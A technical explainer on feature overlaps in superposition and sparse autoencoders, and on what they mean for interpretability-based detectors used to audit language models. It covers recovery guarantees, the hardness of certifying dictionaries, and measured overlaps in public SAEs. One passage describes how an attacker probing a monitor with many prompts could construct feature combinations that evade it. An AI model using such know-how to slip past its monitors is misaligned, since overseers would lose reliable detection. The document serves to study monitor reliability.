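Random directions are extremely unlikely to produce overlaps well above the typical largest one. The next table shows how many pairs in the smaller dictionary would overlap by at least a given amount if the directions were random, alongside the maximum number that Markov's inequality allows given the mean squared overlap.

| Overlap of at least | Expected pairs, random directions | Most pairs the mean permits |
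|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 740,000 | 17,500,000 |
| 0.15 | 4,000 | 7,770,000 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 4,370,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 2,800,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.0000000025 | 1,940,000 |

A random dictionary of this size therefore has about a 1 in 400 million chance of containing even one pair with an overlap of 0.3, the overlap of features A and B in the earlier example. This result depends on the directions being random, which is a much stronger assumption than a low average overlap.

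Adding features raises the largest overlap only slowly. With 100 times as many features in 768 dimensions, its median would rise from 0.209 to 0.256. An even chance of a pair at 0.3 would require about 270 million features in 768 dimensions and about 2 × 10²⁴ in 2,304 dimensions. A random pair at 0.9 in 768 dimensions would require around 10¹³⁹ features. More generally, Cai and Jiang proved that the largest overlap tends to zero if ln N is small compared with D, and approaches a fixed value between 0 and 1 only if N grows exponentially with D.

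Increasing the width is much more effective. Doubling D to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features would reduce the median largest overlap to 0.148. In very few dimensions, even a small set of random vectors can contain large overlaps. Cai and colleagues calculate that among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, the largest overlap can reach about 0.6. They see this as a warning about spurious correlation, since a researcher with 30 observations of each of 50 unrelated variables could find two that look closely related.

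The largest overlap varies so little between random dictionaries that it can be used to test for randomness. Cai and colleagues propose rejecting randomness when the smallest angle between any two vectors is too small. In the example, a single pair with an overlap above 0.23 would be good evidence that the directions were not random. The mean squared overlap, by contrast, barely changed when one pair's overlap rose to 0.9.

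The test is weaker at detecting mild departures from randomness that affect every vector. In their simulations with five-dimensional vectors, it rejected randomness 99% of the time when the entries had a correlation of 0.9, but only 18% of the time at 0.5. It would make sense to report the test result together with the average overlap.

Random placement also does not minimize the largest overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that optimally placed directions would have essentially the same average largest overlap as random ones at practical network widths. That appears to be wrong for their own benchmark of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, where the Welch bound is only about 0.035. Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011) note in *Two are better than one* that dictionaries can attain this bound only when N is below D², and the benchmark is well within that limit of about 590,000.

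Lu describes explicit designs that fit D² directions into D dimensions with a largest overlap of 1/√D. One uses complex numbers and works when the number of dimensions is a prime of at least 5, such as 383. Splitting each complex coordinate into its real and imaginary parts then gives 146,689 directions in 766 real dimensions, and no two overlap by more than 0.051. The closest pair in a random dictionary of 16,384 features overlaps four times as much. A trained network's largest overlap could therefore be considerably smaller or considerably larger than chance would produce, and only measuring its directions can show which.

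### How strong the interfering feature is

Whether an overlap of 0.21 matters depends on how strong the interfering feature is relative to the detector's threshold. If the detector's own feature is absent, a false alarm occurs when

strength of the other feature / detector's threshold > 1 / overlap

At a positive overlap of 0.21, an interfering feature triggers the detector once it is more than about 4.8 times as strong as the threshold. A feature ten times as strong as the threshold produces a reading of 2.1 times the threshold. At the typical overlap of 0.036, the interfering feature would have to be about 28 times as strong as the threshold to trigger the detector.

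Because the tail is thin, the number of collisions is very sensitive to this ratio. If features reach four times the threshold, a collision requires an overlap of 0.25, and the random dictionary has only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of containing any such pair. At five times the threshold, as in the earlier example of A and B, the required overlap is 0.2 and about three pairs qualify. At ten times the threshold, the required overlap is 0.1 and about 740,000 pairs qualify, or 90 for every feature. Roughly half of these overlaps are positive and could cause false alarms.

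The auditor's choice of threshold also affects the ratio. Halving a detector's threshold to catch weaker signals has the same effect on false alarms as doubling the strength of every other feature. With interfering features at strength 5, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 would increase the number of collisions in the dictionary from about three to about 740,000, with the same directions.

Artificial tests can easily understate this problem. Features in the standard version of SynthSAEBench have average strengths between 4 and 5 and usually vary by much less than that, so one active feature is rarely ten times as strong as another. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary much more, every type of SAE got worse at detecting features. They attribute this to the difficulty of telling a weak feature from cross-talk. For a detector in a real model, a largest overlap of 0.21 is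 reassuring only if the auditor also knows how strong the other features can get.

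## Can a readout work on nearly every input and still fail on particular combinations?

Yes, because an input can activate dozens of interfering features at once, whereas the last section's comparisons involved only one at a time. The features' cross-talk can add up, and some groups of directions cancel out entirely. Ruling out such failures usually takes many more dimensions than making them rare, and checking a given dictionary for them may take an impractical amount of computation.

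### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues give a very small example in which three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair overlaps by −0.5. Each feature is read out along its own direction, and a ReLU is applied to the result. If only one feature is active, at strength t, its reading is t and the other two readings are −t/2. The ReLU sets those two to zero, so the output is exactly right at any strength.

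If all three features are active at the same strength, their contributions to the activation vector add up to zero. The vector is then the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder, however complicated, can tell the two inputs apart. This can also happen when the strengths are unequal, because adding the same amount to all three never changes the vector. For example, strengths of 5, 3 and 2 give the same vector as 3, 1 and 0.

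The failure is milder when two features are active. If they are equally strong, the ReLU readout gives both at half their true strength. A better decoder could correct this, because no other combination of one or two features produces the same vector.

If three features are each independently active on one input in a hundred, all three are active together on one input in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs would have about a 1% chance of including such a case.

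The sizes of the pairwise overlaps aren't enough to detect the problem either. Three directions in three-dimensional space can all overlap by +0.5, which gives the same coherence of 0.5, but a linear readout can recover every combination of them exactly.

### Guarantees for every combination

A uniform guarantee is a bound that holds for every allowed input. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng work out how many dimensions this guarantee requires when the readouts are linear. The allowed inputs have at most k active features, each with a strength between −1 and 1. On all of these inputs, every feature's reading must be within a tolerance ε of its true strength.

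With N features in total and k of them active, a number of dimensions D of order k² log N is provably enough, and D must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(N/k). The total number of features matters little because it enters only through a logarithm, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions required.

Suppose each feature is read out along its own direction, and no two directions overlap by more than μ, called the coherence. Then k active features add at most kμ to any reading, so the guarantee holds if μ is at most ε/k. Random directions reach that coherence once the width D is of order k² log N / ε², so a width of that order is sufficient.

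Proving that so many dimensions are necessary is harder, because large overlaps between feature directions don't always cause cross-talk. Garg and colleagues give the example of overlapping "cat" and "happy" directions. Each feature's readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so it recovers its own feature's strength exactly, like the readout that removed B's cross-talk from A in the earlier example.

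The same idea works for a large dictionary. Suppose the directions c₁, …, c_N are nearly perpendicular, and two further directions, a and b, are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Feature i has the direction cᵢ + 3a and the readout cᵢ + 3b. Any two feature directions overlap by about 0.9 because they share a large component along a. The readouts have almost no component along a, so the shared part barely affects them. However, the small leftover overlaps can count up to 16 times as much as before, and the longer readouts pick up about three times as much of the residual.

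Because of such cases, the proof of the lower bound uses the table of dot products rᵢ · fⱼ instead of the overlaps between feature directions. The diagonal entries of this table must be close to 1. The table has N rows, but at most D of them are linearly independent, so its rank is at most D.

An off-diagonal entry is large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. If a row has 2k large entries, at least k of them have the same sign. Activating the features for k of those same-sign entries at full strength shifts the reading by more than ε, which breaks the guarantee. It is therefore enough to show that a layer with too few dimensions always has such a row.

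A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if D is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must contain an interfering pair, meaning a pair with a large entry in at least one direction. For a million features and k = 34, the proof uses groups of N/(4k + 1), or about 7,300 features.

Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then gives the minimum number of interfering pairs. The minimum occurs when the million features are divided into about 7,300 clusters of 137 and each feature interferes only with the 136 others in its cluster. Each interfering pair guarantees at least one large entry, so the rows contain at least 68 large entries on average, which is 2k.

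Adding a bias and a ReLU barely changes the result. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for features that are either on or off, where a detector only has to decide whether its feature is present. A bias and a ReLU never reverse the order of two readings, so if they separate the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, a threshold on the linear reading can too. The filtering described earlier reduces average error but doesn't avoid the k² requirement for a uniform guarantee.

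The lower bound describes how the required width grows, but Garg and colleagues do not calculate its constant. Their proof for numerical strengths also requires N to exceed 5k³/ε², which is about 786,000 for k = 34 and a tolerance of 0.5. The bound therefore gives no minimum width for the example dictionary of 16,384 features.

### Guarantees for a combination chosen beforehand

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, studies a per-input guarantee, which is weaker. Someone first chooses which features are active and how strong they are, without looking at the directions. A random draw then sets the feature directions, and each feature's own direction is its readout. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over that draw, all N readings are within ε of the true strengths, provided that

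D ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2N/δ)

This grows as k log N instead of k² log N because, with random directions, the k terms of a feature's cross-talk partly cancel. Their sum is typically around √(k/D), compared with about k/√D if they all had the same sign. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such sums, limits the chance of an error above ε to 2e^(−Dε²/2k) for each feature. Multiplying this bound by N and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula.

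Suppose 34 of the 16,384 features are active, which is the average in SynthSAEBench. For a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 4,080 dimensions. If active features have strength 1, then 0.5 is the largest tolerance that lets a threshold separate them from inactive ones.

Detecting weak features requires many more dimensions. To detect a feature at strength 0.4 while others are at strength 1, the tolerance must fall to 0.2. The formula then gives about 25,500 dimensions, which is more than the number of features. Reserving half of the 0.5 tolerance for noise in the activations also raises the requirement, from 4,080 dimensions to about 16,300.

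The formula is somewhat cautious, since using a Gaussian tail reduces the figure of 4,080 to about 3,400. Vompa compared Gaussian estimates of the failure rate with simulations of up to 4,096 features, with up to 24 active at a time and 40,000 trials per setting. The estimates agreed well with the simulations when failures were rare. The comparison covers only failure rates of at least 0.25%, because Vompa required 100 observed failures for a reliable measurement.

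With 768 dimensions, as in the benchmark, these simple readouts make many large errors even on ordinary inputs. If all active features have strength 1 and directions are random, the typical cross-talk is √(34/768), or about 0.21. Each detector then has about a 1.7% chance of being off by more than 0.5, so around 290 of the 16,384 readings would be that far off on an average input.

Particular combinations are far worse. For a typical feature in that dictionary, activating the four features with the largest positive overlaps is enough to push its reading above 0.5 when the feature itself is absent. Activating the 34 features with the largest overlaps would push the reading to about 3.9.

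### The cost of covering every combination

If coherence is the only evidence, a uniform guarantee at the same tolerance requires a coherence of at most 0.5/34, or 0.0147. Reaching that coherence takes about 180,000 dimensions, according to the approximation for the closest random pair. The explicit constants in Garg and colleagues' proof give about 222,000 dimensions for a 99% chance of success.

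These figures are more than ten times the number of features. Giving every feature its own perpendicular direction would take only 16,384 dimensions and remove cross-talk. At this size, the coherence argument therefore offers no useful guarantee for random directions in superposition.

The argument is loose partly because it assumes that all 34 overlaps have the largest size in the dictionary and the same sign. A tighter calculation applies Hoeffding's inequality separately to each of the roughly 10¹⁰⁵ ways to choose 34 features out of 16,384. For strengths between 0 and 1, requiring the failure probabilities to add up to at most 1% gives about 70,000 dimensions. The logarithm of the number of combinations is roughly proportional to k, which explains the extra factor of k in the uniform guarantee.

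Carefully designed directions would need far fewer dimensions than random ones. The explicit low-overlap construction described earlier would reach the required coherence with about 9,300 dimensions. By the Welch bound, no dictionary of this size could reach it with fewer than about 3,600.

| Guarantee for N = 16,384, k = 34 and tolerance 0.5 | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| One combination chosen beforehand, random directions, 1% failure | 4,080 |
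| Every combination, explicit low-overlap design | 9,300 |
| Every combination, one perpendicular dimension per feature | 16,384 |
| Every combination, random directions, separate bound for each, 1% failure | 70,000 |
| Every combination, random directions, coherence alone | 180,000 |

The large gap between the guarantees for random directions is thus partly due to the randomness. Whether training comes anywhere near a low-overlap design is an empirical question.

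### What coherence can certify at a given width

An auditor usually can't choose the width, but can use the coherence of an existing dictionary to certify how many features can be active. The earlier uniqueness condition, k < ½ × (1 + 1/largest overlap), gives a limit that holds for any type of decoder.

To see why this works, suppose two different combinations of up to k features produced the same activation vector. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k feature directions that equals zero. The other directions, at most 2k − 1 of them, would have to cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can contribute at most the largest overlap times that weight. They can't do this if (2k − 1) × largest overlap is below 1, which is the same condition rearranged.

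The three directions at 120 degrees have a largest overlap of 0.5, so the coherence guarantee covers them only when k, the number of active features, is 1. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the earlier limits were 2 active features with random directions and 14 at the Welch bound. *Probabilistic Recovery Guarantees for Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2012) calls the general problem the "square-root bottleneck", because the Welch bound limits coherence guarantees to k of order √D.

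Many SAEs for language models are well beyond this limit. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use the condition in a theorem about small groups of latents that together represent a curved structure, such as the days of the week. They trained their SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. Their smaller dictionaries have eight times as many latents as dimensions, and at that size the Welch bound limits the certificate to 34 active latents, even with ideally placed directions. Coherence therefore can't rule out different combinations producing the same vector in these SAEs, although that may never happen.

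### One dictionary and many combinations

The probability in Vompa's theorem is over random draws of the dictionary, with the combination chosen beforehand. An auditor instead has one fixed dictionary and encounters many different combinations. If the readout fails on a combination at particular feature strengths, it gives the same wrong reading every time that combination occurs at those strengths, including in repeated tests.

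The theorem implies that most random dictionaries of sufficient width, once fixed, handle most combinations. If each combination fails in at most 1% of random dictionaries, then the average dictionary fails on at most 1% of combinations. By Markov's inequality, no more than one dictionary in ten fails on over 10% of them. But a dictionary that fails on 1% of 10¹⁰⁵ combinations still fails on 10¹⁰³, and we can't tell from the theorem which ones they are.

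Sparse-recovery researchers call these two kinds of guarantee "forall" and "foreach". Porat and Strauss (2010), in *Sublinear Time, Measurement-Optimal, Sparse Recovery For All*, explain that they differ in the order of the quantifiers. A forall guarantee means that one random draw works for all inputs, while a foreach guarantee means that each input has a high chance of success over the draw, though no single draw has to work for all of them.

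Porat and Strauss point out that a foreach guarantee is unsafe when inputs can depend on the dictionary. Someone who sees how a system reacts to earlier inputs may learn enough to construct a combination whose directions cancel. This is a realistic concern for a monitor on a language model if an attacker can submit many prompts and see which ones it flags.

Vompa assumes that the directions are independent of which features occur together, but training makes them dependent even without an attacker. Training adjusts the directions to the combinations in its data and, as in the toy models, can leave large overlaps between features that rarely occur together. A trained dictionary could therefore be better than a random one on common combinations and worse on rare ones. Vompa acknowledges that the connection to the workings of language models "remains speculative".

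Another type of result is closer to an auditor's situation because it applies to a fixed dictionary and covers most combinations. *Model Selection* (2009) analyzes one-step thresholding, which takes the dot product of the activation vector with every feature direction and keeps the features whose dot products are large enough. This amounts to a set of simple linear detectors.

The guarantee depends on the coherence and the average coherence, both of which anyone with the dictionary can compute. Each feature has a mean signed overlap with the other N − 1 features, and the average coherence is the largest absolute value of that mean for any feature. It is high when some feature's overlaps mostly have the same sign, so that the cross-talk from many active features doesn't cancel.

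Bajwa and colleagues describe how the method succeeds for most sets of active features, however strongly those features are active, if both quantities are small enough. An auditor could therefore measure the two quantities instead of assuming a random dictionary. But "most" is calculated as if all sets of the same size were equally likely, and in real text some features appear together far more often than others. The sets on which the method fails could include ones that an auditor cares about.

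### Decoders that consider features together

The k² requirement applies to readouts that measure each feature separately. A decoder can instead search for a short list of features that together account for the activation vector. The standard method of basis pursuit finds the feature strengths that reproduce the vector exactly and have the smallest total absolute value. With suitable feature directions, it recovers every combination of up to k features when D is of order k log(N/k), as Shi and colleagues explain.

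This is a strong objection to pessimism about superposition, because the width needed for a uniform guarantee grows only about as fast as the width needed for a per-input guarantee. For N = 16,384 features with k = 34 active, k log(N/k) is about 210. A width of 768 would be enough if the constant multiplying this term were no larger than about 3.6.

Some evidence suggests that such decoders also help with real activations. Matching pursuit finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activation vector, and repeats. Vompa compared SAEs that use this method with TopK SAEs on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the loss by 0.100 for TopK and by 0.041 for matching pursuit.

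Vompa attributes the improvement to the few extremely strong features in language-model activations. Matching pursuit can subtract these before they distort the readings of weaker ones, and this distortion is the kind of cross-talk that makes a moderate overlap dangerous. With four iterations, a different iterative decoder that Vompa designed did about as well as TopK, and it did worse with more. The loss is an average over inputs, so this experiment doesn't show how any of the decoders handle rare combinations.

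No decoder can recover three directions that cancel, so basis pursuit's guarantee has to rely on a property of the dictionary. The usual choice is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property for k and δ if

(1 − δ) × Σ sᵢ² ≤ ‖Σ sᵢ fᵢ‖² ≤ (1 + δ) × Σ sᵢ²

for every choice of strengths sᵢ with at most k of them nonzero. Here ‖Σ sᵢ fᵢ‖ is the length of the activation vector. Perpendicular directions satisfy this with δ = 0, so the property means that every group of k directions behaves almost as if it were perpendicular. The three directions at 120 degrees fail for k = 3, because at equal strengths the activation vector has length zero. According to Weed (2017), in *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard*, a δ below 1/3 is enough for basis pursuit to recover every combination of k features.

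Random dictionaries very probably have the property when k is below roughly D/log N. An auditor, however, has a trained dictionary and would need to check it. Coherence provides a quick check, since δ is at most (k − 1) times the coherence, which is the largest overlap. With a coherence of 0.21, this bound guarantees that δ is below 1/3 only for k = 2. Checking every group of 34 directions would mean going through about 10¹⁰⁵ of them.

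Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that testing a dictionary for restricted isometry is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently for all dictionaries unless P = NP. They showed that a fast test would also give a fast way to decide whether a dictionary contains k linearly dependent directions, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

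That proof uses values of δ extremely close to 1, so it leaves open whether a rougher, more practical test might be easy. Weed showed that, for every δ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard even to distinguish dictionaries that have the property from those that fail a much weaker version, with k smaller and δ larger by certain constant factors.

Both results concern the worst case, so some dictionaries could still be easy to check. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) studied random dictionaries in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*. They compared an ordinary random dictionary with one containing a hidden group of at most k directions that nearly cancel. Any reliable certificate would have to distinguish between them.

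For k between about √D and D/log N, they give evidence that this takes roughly N^(k²/D) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. They prove the lower bound for a broad class of algorithms based on low-degree polynomials. Extending it to all algorithms requires a conjecture whose predictions have matched the best known methods on many similar problems.

The exponent is only about 1.5 when k = 34 and D = 768, so this evidence doesn't rule out a practical certificate for the small example. Some of Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs have 256 active latents in 4,096 dimensions, which gives an exponent of 16. For 32,768 latents, that would mean around 10⁷² steps.

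A trained dictionary is neither random nor deliberately difficult, so it might have structure that makes certification easier. An auditor who relies on sparse recovery would still have to find and use that structure. Checking one linear detector is much simpler, because its worst combination is the k features with the largest cross-talk on its readout.

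## How do the directions in trained models differ from random ones?

Unlike random directions, trained directions depend on which features occur together. Training tends to separate features that often interfere with each other, but does little to separate those that are rarely active together. It can also place correlated features close together when their cross-talk improves the readings. Trained directions can therefore overlap much more than the roughly 0.21 that chance would produce in the earlier example of 16,384 features. Nobody knows how many high-overlap pairs large language models contain, because most published measurements come from SAEs, which create close pairs of their own.

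### How often an overlap causes an error

Training minimises an average loss, so it counteracts an overlap only in proportion to the frequency and size of the errors it causes. Suppose features A and B have an overlap of −c, and each is independently active on a share p of inputs, always at strength 1.

With a linear readout along A's own direction, B shifts the reading of A by −c whenever B is active, whether or not A is. One active feature is enough to cause an error. If a ReLU follows the readout, B causes no error on its own, because the ReLU replaces −c with the correct value of zero. The reading is wrong only when both features are active, and it is then 1 − c instead of 1. The expected squared error in the reading of A is therefore

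linear readout: p × c²

ReLU readout: p² × c²

The slope of the loss, which determines how hard training pushes the two directions apart, also differs by a factor of p. With the ReLU, the push is 100 times weaker for features active on 1% of inputs and a million times weaker for features active on one token in a million. Two independent features that rare would be active together only about ten times in 10 trillion training tokens.

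The opposed pair that shares a single dimension, described earlier, is the extreme case, with c = 1.

A positive overlap is harder to correct for. If the overlap is +c, B alone gives A a false reading of c. The network can remove this with a bias of −c, then scale by 1/(1 − c) so that A still reads 1 when it is active alone. Errors then occur only when both features are active, as before. But this works only if feature strengths are fixed, because a strong B still causes a false reading despite the bias, as in the earlier example. Real features vary in strength, so training probably penalizes negative overlaps less than positive ones.

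Real features aren't independent either, so the share of inputs on which both features are active should replace p². If A and B are each active on 1% of inputs, that share is 1% when they always occur together and zero when they never do. In the second case, this part of the loss doesn't penalize overlap between their directions.

Crowding and correlation between features can both bring two directions together in a trained model. Crowding can do this because N directions in D dimensions must have at least a certain total squared overlap, and training reduces the loss by moving that overlap to pairs where it rarely matters. Weak pressure to separate two directions doesn't bring them together by itself.

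### When cross-talk helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies correlated features using real text. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions. Each input records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and there are about 1.6 million training inputs. The network is the same as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. This setup has realistic correlations, but the researchers still know every true feature and its direction.

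The simplest case of helpful cross-talk is two words that always occur together and share a single dimension. If both have the same direction, with a squared length of ½, each word contributes ½ to its own reading and ½ to the other's, so both readings are 1. If one word appeared alone, both readings would be ½.

The same idea works for larger groups. If the correlations are strong enough for all the inputs to fit in D dimensions, a linear network can reconstruct them perfectly. Ignoring the bias, the cross-talk on feature i is then

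cross-talk on i = (1 − ‖fᵢ‖²) × sᵢ

where ‖fᵢ‖ is the length of its direction and sᵢ is its strength. A word with a squared length of 0.3 supplies 30% of its own reading, and the words around it supply the other 70%. If the word is absent, their contributions cancel. Real text fits only approximately, which leaves some error for the bias and ReLU to remove.

Prieto and colleagues identify two conditions that favour this arrangement when the data have such correlations. One is a tight bottleneck, meaning that D is much smaller than N. The other is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Filtering out cross-talk requires directions of length close to 1, so the squared weights add up to about N. Using the correlations requires a total of only about D. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200.

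The first experiment varied the width of a ReLU network trained on 12 artificial features with circular correlations, like those between months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposed pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular. The same two features can therefore have a large positive overlap, an overlap near −1 or no overlap, depending on the network's width.

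On the Wikipedia data with D = 200, words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened at D = 800 and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, because January occurs with February and December more often than with August. None of the months was perpendicular to the others, but a linear readout explained 98% of their variance.

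The direction for "Christmas" was aligned with those of the months it tends to occur with, so "December" increased its reading. A text that mentions every month has little effect on that reading, because the months' directions are arranged in a circle and their contributions nearly cancel.

The network's reading of "Beatles" depended heavily on associated words. The network failed almost completely to reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but on ordinary text its readings explained more than half of the variance. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reading. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and ReLU suppressed the false positive.

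That suppression also lowers the reading when the word appears in an unusual context. The reading for "Christmas" on its own was only about 0.2 instead of 1. A detector that relied on this kind of support could do well on typical examples but miss its feature in an unfamiliar setting.

Not every word depended on its neighbours in this way. In the network with D = 800, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Prieto and colleagues can't yet fully explain when each mechanism dominates, and their main network is far simpler than a language model. But they found similar clusters and circles when they trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to record which words had appeared so far.

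### Close pairs with related and unrelated meanings

The directions for "Christmas" and "December" are close because the two features are often active together, but two unrelated features could have directions just as close because they are almost never active together. An overlap of 0.6 could arise either way, so an auditor would also need to know what the features mean and how often they are active together.

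A close pair with related meanings can still be harmful. Prieto and colleagues found that even words the network reconstructed poorly tended to be in the right cluster. The network had placed them near related words but lacked the room to tell them apart accurately. If "deception" and "persuasion" were close for this reason, a deception detector might fire on honest persuasive writing, and a reviewer might find the false alarm plausible.

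Vectors can also be close because they encode similar values of a quantity that the network computes with. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities. The training data contained no correlations between cities, but the network's vectors encoded their coordinates, and a linear probe recovered the locations of held-out cities well. Cities with similar vectors along the directions that encoded coordinates were close on the map, and a shortage of dimensions did not cause this similarity.

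There is some evidence that high overlap usually reflects similar use. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. When a latent from one overlapped by more than 0.5 with a latent from the other, the overlap predicted well how similarly they fired, with an R² of 0.87. However, two SAEs trained on the same model often find the same feature, so many of these pairs are probably one feature found twice. The result is much weaker evidence about two close latents in the same SAE.

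*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes four ways to compare latents: by decoder direction, activation pattern, effect on the model's output, or description in words. Two latents could match on one of these and differ on another.

### Overlaps in SAE dictionaries

The true directions in a language model are unknown, so researchers mostly measure overlaps between the decoder directions of SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) includes histograms of these overlaps for SAEs trained on the final layers of four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. Each SAE had 25 times as many latents as dimensions. For standard designs, such as ReLU and TopK SAEs, the overlaps were sharply concentrated around zero. SAEs that use matching pursuit, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it, had many more overlaps away from zero.

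Like an average, a histogram can hide a few near-duplicates among millions of ordinary pairs.

In the same paper, matching-pursuit SAEs had more overlap than standard SAEs across the whole dictionary, as measured by the Babel function, but less among latents active on the same input. The researchers explain that a matching-pursuit dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they aren't active together. They found the same pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories.

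*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* presents the Babel function as preferable to coherence, the largest single overlap, because one unusual pair can make coherence "misleadingly high". This concern is sensible when comparing SAE designs, and it may help explain why researchers seldom publish the largest overlap. But the unusual pair may be the one that matters to an auditor.

Overlaps in a dictionary can also come from a badly chosen training setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with five perpendicular features, of which two are active on average. One feature, P, tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned the true directions. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved this SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired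 some of P's direction.

The four latents now overlap with each other, although the true features don't. If each latent were its true direction plus half of P's, any two of them would overlap by 0.2, and each would overlap with P's true direction by 0.45. When P instead tended to be absent while the others were present, the latents acquired a negative amount of P's direction.

In real models, the correct number of active latents is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. When they reduced the number of active latents below about 200, the mean absolute overlap rose sharply. The latents also worked best as probes at around 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents. If that is too few, some of the overlap in their dictionaries comes from mixing correlated features and not from the model's own directions.

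The curve for Gemma had a broad, shallow minimum, so the method is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. Training history may also matter. In artificial data, SAEs that started with too few active latents still had many wrong directions after the researchers raised the number to the correct value, while SAEs that started with too many recovered.

### How feature splitting creates near-duplicates

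A larger SAE often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as text. A small SAE has one latent for it, while a larger SAE has separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

The new latents all have to reconstruct the part of the activation that base64 texts share, so their directions are similar. If each latent were an equal mix of a common direction and its own individual direction, with all of these perpendicular to one another, any two latents would overlap by 0.5. If each contained three times as much of the common direction as of its individual one, they would overlap by 0.9.

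SAEs split features partly because training rewards them for using few latents at once. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) illustrates this with two features, A and B, that are sometimes active together. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs two active latents when both are present. If it adds a third latent for "A and B", it never needs more than one. When A and B are perpendicular and equally strong, the third direction lies halfway between them and overlaps with each by 0.71. The dictionary then contains two high-overlap pairs, although the model's two features don't overlap.

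Some SAEs penalise the total strength of the active latents instead of their number, which also favours a combined latent. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the total is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with the combined one. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that this penalty can favour additional directions even when the existing ones already span the space.

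A related problem, absorption, occurs when one feature is always accompanied by a more general one, as in the earlier example of "short" and words beginning with S. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduces this with artificial features whose true directions are perpendicular. The specific feature's latent adds the general feature's direction to its own, so the SAE can use one latent instead of two when both features are present. If the two features are equally strong and the specific latent absorbs the general direction fully, the two latents overlap by 0.71.

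Features that occupy several dimensions could produce even closer pairs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly, as each latent covered a smaller arc. With 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbours would overlap by 0.97. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as active features usually vary in strength, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. This makes such extreme splitting less likely in real models.

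The split latents don't always have distinct meanings. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes SAEs that used ten or more latents for one two-valued attribute, the order of two names in a sentence. Each latent fired on a different small set of examples and had no clear meaning. The latents were more similar across random seeds and training datasets than expected by chance, so overfitting alone doesn't explain them.

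*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives further evidence that feature splitting depends on the method. The researchers compared transcoders, which imitate a network's computation using sparse latents, with a technique that divides the network's weights into components. The number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to transcoder size, while the number of weight components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 however many the researchers allowed. They also checked that the larger transcoders were splitting existing features rather than finding new ones.

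### The largest published overlaps

Few papers report numbers for the upper tail of the overlap distribution. More often, papers plot each latent's overlap with its nearest neighbour and treat it as a sign of splitting, as *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) does. Liu and colleagues' study of output heads also left out the largest overlap.

Michaud and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They found that latents overlapped with their nearest neighbours substantially more than random directions would. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents overlapped with their nearest neighbour by more than 0.97. One SAE has about 262,000 latents. Among that many random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap would be only about 0.14.

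Michaud and colleagues checked the extreme pairs in this SAE and found that the nearest neighbours did not fire once across more than 250 million tokens. A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. The researchers suspect that the SAE briefly used several latents for one feature and then stopped using the spare ones, but they haven't confirmed this.

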